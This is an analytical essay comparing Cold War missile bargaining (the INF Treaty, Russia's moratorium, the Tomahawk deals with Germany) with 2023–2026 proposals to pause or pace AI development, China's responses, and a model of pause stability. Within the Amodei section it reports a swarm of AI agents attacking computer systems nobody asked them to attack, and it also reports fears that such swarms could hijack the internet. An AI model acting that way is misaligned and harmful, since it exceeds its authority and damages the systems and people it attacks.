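In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile that broke the INF Treaty. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 km. In February 2019 the Trump administration said the United States would leave the treaty in six months unless Russia destroyed the missile.

Much as in 1981, Russia would have had to scrap missiles it had deployed, while the United States would have gone without missiles it did not yet have. But this time Russia had inherited a promise to have no such missiles. If the American accusation was correct, Washington was asking Russia to keep that promise, and Russia could not fairly demand anything in return. Russia kept the missile, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later.

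President Vladimir Putin then offered a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in "any given region" until American ones arrived there (quoted in Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). NATO rejected the offer almost at once because it believed Russia already had such missiles in place. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Washington had told its allies that Russia had four battalions of the 9M729, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks Russia may since have added a fifth.

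As with Brezhnev's freeze, the value of Putin's offer depended on whether one counted missiles already deployed. If the 9M729 had the range the United States alleged, Russia would have kept several battalions of them while NATO had no equivalent. If Russia was telling the truth about the missile's range, neither side would have had any missiles of the kind the moratorium covered.

Inspections might have settled that, and in October 2020 Putin suggested some. NATO could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russia could check that American missile defence launchers in Romania and Poland were unable to fire offensive missiles. This was more than Brezhnev had offered with his freeze, but the inspections would not have covered missiles elsewhere in western Russia.

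NATO then gave up part of what it might have traded. *NATO members set to say they won't deploy land-based nukes in Europe* (Gould 2021) reported in June 2021 that the allies were about to oppose any deployment of ground-based nuclear missiles in Europe. The only ground-based missiles that NATO could still plan to deploy there, and that Russia had to worry about, were those with conventional warheads.

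In December 2021 Russia proposed a formal agreement under which neither it nor the United States would put such missiles outside its own territory, or in any part of its territory from which they could hit the other. The same terms would have kept American missiles out of Europe while letting Russia keep 9M729s near its western border, where they threatened European capitals but could not reach the United States. Washington still said in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits, but it withdrew from the talks after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month.

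### The German deployment and the position in 2026

In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would temporarily station a Typhon unit in Germany. Typhon is a ground-based launcher for Tomahawk cruise missiles and shorter-range SM-6s. The German government saw the deployment as a stopgap until European countries had built their own long-range missiles. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned in April 2025 that American deployments in Europe and Asia would end the moratorium.

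On 4 August 2025 Russia abandoned its moratorium on deploying short- and intermediate-range missiles. The foreign ministry said that events were "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, as quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short, intermediate-range missiles*. Its evidence included US Army exercises that had taken the Typhon missile system to the Philippines and Australia. There were still no Typhons in Germany, and Washington was already reviewing the plan to deploy them there.

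Russia had already fired the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, at Ukraine in November 2024. Three days before the ministry's statement, Putin said serial production had begun, and Belarus expected to host the missile in 2026. Ending the moratorium removed a political obstacle to deployments Moscow was already preparing. Like NATO in 1979, Russia was also responding to missiles it expected its rival to deploy, but this time the rival's plan soon failed.

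By May 2026 the Trump administration had effectively shelved the planned missile deployment in Germany as part of a US troop withdrawal, according to Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike ‘gap’ caused by planned US drawdown* (2026). n-tv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relayed a media report that Pentagon officials feared the missiles would provoke Russia. If that report is right, Russia's fear of a real deployment gave Washington something to bargain with, but Washington dropped the plan and got nothing in return.

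Germany decided to buy the missiles itself. On 9 July Chancellor Friedrich Merz told lawmakers he had reached a deal with Washington for Tomahawks, and German officials said the United States had promised to approve the sale, including Typhon launchers, in August. Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026) reports that the number is classified. NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte called the plan excellent news and tried to reassure Moscow about it, according to Tageblatt's *US-Raketen für Deutschland* (2026).

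German ownership of the Tomahawks would complicate any future trade. Like West Germany's own Pershings in 1987, the missiles would fall outside any Russian-American agreement unless Germany made a separate promise.

Russia's objections have shifted toward northern Europe. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that stationing American missile systems in Europe, particularly in Norway, would destroy the basis for talks with Washington on strategic weapons, according to Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (2026). European governments seem more interested in talking. In November European diplomats told the Financial Times they were ready to discuss measures to prevent a conflict with Russia, including limits on missile deployments, according to Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026).

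### Firm and doubtful plans

The table compares these cases with the two missile bargains of the 1980s. The second column gives the weapon one side would have stopped or scrapped, and the third describes how likely that weapon was to enter service.

| Case | Weapon at stake | How firm it was | What the other side would have given up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes, 1921 | 15 American capital ships | under construction | British and Japanese ships, old and new | treaty |
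| Baruch, 1946 | Soviet atomic bomb | firm, but many Americans thought it distant | American bombs, in a later stage | no agreement |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | most of Safeguard | one site well advanced, Senate divided | most future Soviet missile defences | treaty |
| Carter, 1977 | MX | six years from a test flight | about half the Soviet heavy missiles | refusal |
| Neutron bomb, 1978 | American neutron warheads | no firm commitment from a host | further SS-20s | Carter dropped the plan |
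| Zero option, 1981 | 572 American missiles | in testing, hosts in doubt | about 600 Soviet missiles | refusal |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 429 American missiles | deployed | 857 deployed Soviet missiles | treaty |
| Putin's moratorium, 2019 | future American missiles in Europe | early development, no host | further Russian missiles | refusal |

All three treaties involved weapons that were at least partly built. When a country's plan to build the weapons was in serious doubt, nobody reached an agreement. The Baruch Plan fits this pattern if what matters is how firm the Soviet plan to build a bomb looked to American officials, since many of them did not expect a Soviet bomb soon.

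This appears to be strong support for the idea that firm plans bring agreement, but its strength depends heavily on a few judgements. If three of the eight plans count as firm and three of the eight cases ended in treaties, the chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 56. Safeguard survived on a tied vote, however, so it could easily be counted as doubtful, and the Soviet bomb was in fact firm, whatever Groves believed. With both changes, the chance of getting a match at least as good as the remaining one by luck rises to about 29 per cent.

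Even the 1 in 56 figure is valid only if the cases are independent and were chosen without knowing how they ended, and neither condition holds. The offers of 1981 and 1987 belong to the same dispute, and the cases are well known and were picked because they resemble the zero option. A fair sample would also include private offers that led to no agreement and weapons that governments cancelled before anyone thought of trading them.

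The offers also differed in how much they demanded. Carter and Reagan had doubtful plans and asked Moscow to scrap hundreds of its best or newest missiles, while the ABM Treaty left Moscow's existing launchers alone. Moscow might have refused Carter and Reagan because they asked for too much, even if it had been certain that their weapons would arrive. Separating the two explanations would require cases of a modest demand backed by a doubtful plan, or a large demand backed by a firm one. The INF Treaty is the best example of the second kind, but here again the change of Soviet leader might explain why Moscow agreed.

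## AI restraint proposals and China's replies, 2023 to 2026

Governments made all the arms offers described so far, but proposals to restrain artificial intelligence have mostly come from campaigners, researchers and the heads of AI companies, who cannot commit a state to anything.

The proposals also differ in their aims. Some would set a shared upper limit on AI capability or on the computing power used to train a model. Others would only slow work on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

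### The pause letter of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model available, eight days earlier. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly.

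OpenAI would have given up six months of work on a successor. Developers with weaker models, which then included all Chinese developers, could have kept training until they caught up with GPT-4. No major laboratory agreed to pause.

Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that that year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers would have learned little from them in the extra time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

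### A draft treaty between the United States and China

In November 2025 four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, went much further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task until somebody could show how to do it safely, which might take decades.

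The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. The coalition would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted.

The upper limit was below the computing power that developers in both countries were already using to train models. By the researchers' estimates, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. Both countries could have kept using their existing models but would have had to train new ones with less computing power.

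To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and check what their owners used them for. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. Someone with a hidden cluster of this size could therefore avoid the approval rules fairly easily but would struggle to train a banned model.

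A limit on computing power weakens over time because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same number of operations. The draft would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce this ban partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which is likely to be harder than counting chips because researchers can work on an idea without a large data centre.

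Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead". They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore press other countries to join and could disrupt AI work in those that refused.

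China would give up its chance to overtake the United States, and both countries would have to let inspectors near their chips. The researchers concede that inspections might reveal sensitive information, the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. It did not yet ask for the slowdown itself. The signers thought the companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

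In his essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines.

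By "pacing" he did not mean a halt to training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. He set out three steps, which did not have to be taken strictly in order:

- Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, for legal reasons.
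- The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would not give up the American lead.

That condition limits how much American companies could slow down. In a critical reply, *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) explains that Amodei would let developers in democracies slow only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that lead were still about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025, the slowdown would fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

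A longer slowdown would require a longer lead, and Amodei proposed to extend America's lead by holding China back. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to act against smuggling and the use of data centres abroad. He also asked it to crack down on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. He predicted that such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily, 2026).

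Amodei's justification was that Chinese projects would take safety risks that American companies were carefully avoiding. Even if nothing went wrong, he thought, the projects would put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but complains that Amodei does not explain how a lead in frontier models would turn into military domination. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could make China fear that it was running out of time to act. In Fearon's model, this fear leads a declining state to attack early.

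In November, Amodei (2026) proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, pace frontier development, and set speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. He still considered a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He restated his third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

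Amodei dealt only briefly with the objection about China. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argued that the United States had other ways to restrain China and was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He also backed three bills on chip controls. Mowshowitz supports the bills but thinks Anthropic's idea of adequate safety falls far short of what is needed.

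Unlike Reagan, who offered a conditional trade, Amodei wants American companies to begin slowing down without waiting for a Chinese promise. He also wants the chip restrictions to continue while the two governments coordinate.

| Proposal | Made by | American developers | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, 2023 | campaigners and researchers | no training beyond GPT-4 for six months | free to catch up with GPT-4, then the same limit |
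| Draft treaty, 2025 | four researchers | no training above 10²⁴ FLOP, research limits, monitored chips | the same |
| Employees' statement, July 2026 | 1,171 company employees | no limit yet | no limit yet |
| Amodei's essays, 2026 | a company head | slow down by no more than their lead, admit evaluators | tighter limits on chips and distillation, with coordination on safety if possible |

### Replies from the Chinese government

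The foreign ministry answered first and fairly mildly. When a journalist asked about Amodei's essay on 14 September, ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report.

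The next day another journalist asked Guo about the American calls for a slowdown and how China judged the risks. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that Guo neither accepted nor rejected the idea of slowing down. He said that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. But he also called for promptly strengthening safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". The day before, Chinese authorities had published a new version of their AI safety framework with an updated classification of risks.

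In his reported answers, Guo objected to confrontation and to the idea that one country or company could settle the matter for everyone. Those answers did not include Brezhnev's complaint that one side would give up more than the other.

The commerce ministry used harsher language, but mostly about a different dispute. In July, American officials had threatened to investigate and possibly sanction Chinese companies for distilling American models. The ministry called this typical "AI hegemonism" in its reply, published in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026). It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised all necessary measures against any real harm to Chinese interests. It also asked Washington for more dialogue on AI.

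According to the same statement, some Chinese models were already in the lead. A government that believes this would find it awkward to argue that a common ceiling would keep it in second place.

The commerce ministry may not have replied to Amodei at all. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that the ministry called his essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony in AI. The Associated Press instead reports that the ministry was answering an accusation of distillation that three American security agencies had made a few days before the essay appeared. The Associated Press version seems more likely, because the ministry was already using the language of hegemony about distillation in its July statement. Either way, the remark is little evidence of what Beijing thinks of a ceiling.

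Xi Jinping promoted an alternative on the weekend that Amodei's essay came out. At a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, he proposed an initiative on open-source AI and said China would take the lead in creating a BRICS open-source community, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). Open-source developers publish their models for others to download and adapt, so Xi's initiative would spread AI capability more widely. It contains no limit on how capable the models may become.

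Chinese officials do not necessarily dismiss the danger. ABC News reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

According to Xinhua, Guo told reporters that China took both the inherent and secondary risks of AI seriously. He called for safeguards against losing control, much the same danger that Amodei had given as a reason to slow down.

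### Replies from Chinese commentators

The complaint that Americans wanted to slow China down came mainly from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, and the experts it interviewed. Their views are compatible with official policy but do not commit the government to anything.

In an editorial on 13 September, the newspaper wrote that Amodei's essay looked like a discussion of global safety but was really a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Xiang Ligang, a telecommunications policy commentator, told the paper that Amodei was contradicting himself. Amodei accepted that pacing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, yet he wanted to restrict China's chips, computing power and access to models, and openly hoped to widen the American lead.

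The passages the newspaper quoted support Xiang's description. Amodei could answer that the restrictions would let American companies slow down without falling behind. That may be consistent from an American point of view, but it gives Beijing little reason to help, because the restrictions would hold China back so that American companies could slow down.

Other experts questioned Amodei's motives. Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open-source models and would benefit if Washington restricted its rivals. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said companies have strong incentives to make AI sound more powerful and dangerous than it is, because this raises their valuations and political importance. People's Daily, which republished the Global Times report, noted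 that some American investors and journalists had similar suspicions.

TASS likewise called Reagan's offer a propaganda ploy in 1981. A commercial motive is a good reason to check Amodei's claims, but it does not show they are false. Whether his terms are fair is a separate question.

Ma Jihua, a telecommunications industry expert, came closest to the old Soviet objection. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published on 16 September, quotes Ma telling the Global Times that when staying ahead gets harder, "you want everyone else to slow down". Ma thought American companies had become nervous because they had watched Chinese models improve so quickly.

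Ma also thought the proposed slowdown was unlikely to become real policy, because companies all wanted others to slow down "while they keep running". Brezhnev had objected to trading existing missiles for planned ones, whereas Ma did not expect the Americans to give up even their plans. Anthropic has only partly addressed this doubt. By November it had begun working with embedded evaluators, who can report on whether a company keeps its safety promises, but admitting them does not by itself slow AI development.

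Two trade researchers made broader criticisms in the same article. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation, thought Americans were assuming that China would treat them as they would treat China. Zhou still wanted more coordination between the major economies, because no country could handle AI alone.

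Lizzi Lee, who studies China at the US-based Asia Society Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that Beijing would obviously ask what kind of safety cooperation Washington wanted while denying China the most advanced computing power.

### The September summit

Chinese commentators were replying to an idea that the American government had not adopted. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, President Donald Trump played down calls for his administration to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". Two days later the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies held accountable for what they created, but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

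Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 28, 2026* (2026), Guo summarized the visit without mentioning AI. He said the two presidents had reached understandings on "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" and had agreed to support each other in hosting two economic summits later in the year.

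The visit produced steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and toward further cooperation, for which Amodei applauds the White House in his second essay. A hotline could help if an AI system got out of control in one country and caused damage in the other, but it would not stop either country from training a more capable model. Amodei also writes that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, has advocated measures like his embedded evaluators for the whole American industry.

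As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have formally offered the other a limit on AI capability or on the computing power used for training. Scher and colleagues have drafted detailed text for such a limit, but they don't represent a government. Amodei's essays give the views of a company head, so Beijing could not make a deal with him even if it liked his terms.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the American law professor Peter Salib (2026) argues that China will never agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to be prepared to threaten restrictions, or "throttling", to encourage a mutual deal in which it would trade them for pacing.

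## Whether a cap on unbuilt AI systems is lopsided

In 1981 the United States had none of the missiles it wanted to ban, while the Soviet Union had about 600. In AI the United States has the most capable models, so a limit low enough to remove existing systems would usually take more from it than from China. Whether a cap is lopsided depends on its level and on what each country has when the cap takes effect.

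### Five kinds of cap

Suppose, for illustration, that a single test could measure AI capability, and that the leading state's best model scored 100 and the trailing state's scored 90.

| Cap | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 120 | may gain 20 points | may gain 30 points | none, once both reach 120 |
| Ceiling of 100 | stops now | may gain 10 points | none, once the trailing state reaches 100 |
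| Freeze | stops at 100 | stops at 90 | 10 |
| Ceiling of 85 | withdraws everything above 85 | withdraws everything above 85 | none |
| Copy of the zero option | cancels a planned model of 120 | withdraws everything above 70 | 30 |

Under a ceiling of 120, both states give up only systems they have not built. The leading state reaches the limit first and must wait there while its rival catches up. The trailing state would be behind during the climb with or without a ceiling, which weakens any complaint it might make about being behind.

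A ceiling of 100, roughly what the 2023 pause letter asked for, stops the leading state at once but does not restrict the trailing state until it catches up. The leading state therefore has more reason to object, if either does.

An AI freeze would preserve the gap between the two states, although it looks even-handed because both stop on the same day. Brezhnev's 1982 freeze would also have preserved a gap, leaving one side with about 600 missiles and the other with none. An AI freeze would be less lopsided than that, but how much less depends on whether a model that scores 100 can do something important that a model scoring 90 cannot. Amodei's plan comes closest to a freeze, because he wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead and would keep the restrictions on China's chips.

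A ceiling of 85 makes both states withdraw models that people are using. The leading state loses 15 points and the trailing state loses five. Researchers in the leading state would still know how they had built the better model, much as the Baruch Plan would have left American physicists knowing how to make a bomb. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would instead let both states keep their existing models.

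Only the last row repeats the zero option, since the trailing state gives up something it has and the leading state cancels something it has not built. Such a trade would be harsher than Reagan's offer, which would have left both sides with no missiles of that class. None of the main American proposals since 2023 explicitly includes this trade, but monitoring chips or limiting model releases might have a similar effect.

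### Chip monitoring and limits on released models

Under the draft treaty, both countries would have to put their existing chips in monitored facilities. Neither would give the chips up, and the United States, which has more of them, would have more to declare. The loss of secrecy might still hurt China more. A Chinese company that had obtained chips in breach of American export controls would have to reveal them, and inspectors would learn how much computing power China had. Both countries would be accepting monitoring of chips they already have, so the exchange does not repeat the zero option. It would become lopsided if only China had to admit inspectors to its data centres.

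Limits on released models are a better candidate. Chinese companies lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 on a long-running index on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it about three months behind Kimi. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) reports that people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen, another Chinese model, three billion times in six months.

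A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would require China to give up the position it already holds in open-weight models. The United States would lose less, because its strongest models are closed. If Washington offered in return not to build its next closed model, the trade would look much like the zero option, which Brezhnev refused.

Unlike the zero option, which covered deployed missiles, a cap on open-weight models would make China give up only future releases, because nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. One reason to treat open-weight models differently is that a developer that discovers a danger in one cannot withdraw it. NATO also had reasons for singling out the SS-20. A limit that falls mainly on one side can be justified, but that side will want something in return.

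### How large the American lead is

The size of the United States' lead over China in AI determines what a freeze would preserve and how long the United States could stop before China caught up. Estimates of the lead range from about two to ten months.

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap seems to have narrowed since. Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones in the first months of 2026.

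Raschka measures the lag in days. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that an American model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight model. When Kimi launched in October, it scored 55 on a different index, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

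These figures may understate the lead. They compare public models, and American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Published test questions can also end up in training data. *How far behind are open models?*, which uses 17 benchmarks, puts open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

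A short average lag can also hide a large gap in one dangerous skill. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when the British and American governments' AI testing bodies examined its ability to attack computer systems in July, it scored 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. K3.1 Pro is much stronger, so the July gap is a poor guide to the current one, but it does show that a freeze based on a general index could preserve a much larger advantage in a particular skill.

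*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. That may be larger than it sounds, because a 3 per cent gap on Epoch AI's index would be about four months of progress. The best models scored a little over 150 on that index at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year.

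The lead may also grow again. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

The two governments would have to agree on a measure before they could agree on a cap. In 1981 Moscow and Washington counted different weapons, so Moscow found parity while Washington found a sevenfold Soviet advantage. Governments could have the same kind of dispute over which test to use for AI.

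### Gan's model of a pause

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long a leading state could stop before its rival overtook it. In the model, the rival progresses through its own research and through diffusion, Gan's term for learning from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the rival catches up.

In the simplest version of the model, the follower's speed is a + δG. Here a is the progress it makes each month through its own research, G is the gap, and δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after

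**T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ**

In the example above, the follower is at 90 and the leader at 100. Suppose the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, so both are gaining about 1.67 points a month. If a is 0.34 and δ is 0.133, the follower's progress after the leader halts is as follows.

| Months after the leader halts | Follower's score | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
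|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 0.34 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 94.1 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 96.9 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 98.8 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 12 | 100.0 | 0.34 | 0 |

At its original speed, the follower would have covered the ten points in six months. It takes 12 months instead because the leader is producing nothing new to learn from, and by the end the follower has only its own slow research to rely on.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption, however. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then calculated how much diffusion would make the two consistent. Diffusion would have to account for about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress in the simple version of the model, and 81 per cent in the full model, where better AI also speeds up research. With an eight-month lag and the same catch-up time, the figure in the simple version is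 58 per cent.

Nobody has measured the true share. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the idea that Chinese models depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved the model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is some evidence of strong Chinese research. But distillation is only one form of diffusion, and Moonshot can also learn from published papers and using American products.

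The catch-up time is much shorter if the lead is nearer to Raschka's estimate. Under the formula, a follower three months behind would catch up in less than four months at the same rate of diffusion.

Gan then considers a pause by both states. Their models stay at 100 and 90, but each country keeps building data centres. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. The later the follower starts to cheat, therefore, the faster it closes the gap. It needs 12 months if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The leader has that long to discover the cheating and restart its own programme.

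The shrinking response window makes the agreement more expensive to police. In Gan's example, a state values a mutual pause at 2.5 and a race at 1.0. Advancing in secret is worth 3.2 if it succeeds, but leads to a race if the rival detects it in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches 32 per cent, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. As the window shrinks, inspectors must find violations faster to keep the chance that high. Eventually this costs more than the 1.5 each state gains by pausing instead of racing.

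With Gan's numbers, that happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last at least 31.8 months. If monitoring costs twice as much, neither state has reason to join.

These dates are not forecasts, because they depend on the values Gan chose for the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the growth of computing power. Gan also assumed that the follower would have 12 months to respond if the leader cheated. The model counts it as a decisive success if the follower overtakes a paused leader. If success instead means being the first state to build AI that outperforms the best human experts, the leader still wins in the main example, even if it ignores the follower's cheating for all 36 months of the planned pause.

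The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. If a pause limits models but not chips, the leading state can keep the same visible lead while losing time to react. A freeze would therefore favour that state less than it appears to, and the advantage would shrink every month. A treaty that also limited the growth of computing power would slow that decline.

### The threat to throttle

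After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2025) argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the rational American response was collaboration. They still want a deal, but now think the United States needs to threaten throttling and withdraw the threat in exchange for pacing.

The threat to throttle resembles the Pershing deployment in that the proposer plans something harmful to its rival and offers to stop in exchange for restraint. It is more credible than the Pershing threat was in 1981, because NATO's missiles needed the consent of five host countries. Washington already restricts sales of advanced chips to China and could tighten those restrictions itself, though it would still need help from the countries that make chipmaking equipment.

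Because some restrictions are already in force, the trade could reverse the terms of 1981. If the United States lifted them in return for China's promise not to build certain future models, Washington would be giving up something that exists for something only planned, and Beijing could hardly raise Brezhnev's objection. But Washington would have to be willing to bargain the restrictions away, and Amodei, for one, wants to keep them while the two governments coordinate.

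China would also have to consider how easily the United States could go back on the deal. The United States would have needed years and several parliamentary votes to return missiles it had removed from Europe, but it could reimpose an export ban almost at once. Chips already in China would stay there, so early delivery would be worth more to Beijing than a promise of future sales.

Throttling may not hurt China enough for its leaders to make a large concession. In Gan's full model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. If that is roughly right, Chinese leaders might prefer to put up with the restrictions, develop their own chips and wait. Soviet leaders also waited, but they had no defence against the Pershing II once it was deployed.

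A threat could also confirm the suspicion it is supposed to overcome. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that a social media account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Thorbecke wants to keep the talks separate from the economic contest, which would protect them from trade disputes but also remove the most obvious thing the United States has to offer.

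Goldstein and Salib are probably right that China would refuse a permanent freeze, but the case for their remedy is weaker. A threat to hold China back gives it a reason to sign only if signing would let it catch up. If the deal leaves China in second place, the threat only makes refusing worse, as the Pershing IIs did for Moscow. Moscow eventually signed, but the treaty left neither side with any missiles of that class.

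### The complaint that a slowdown favours China

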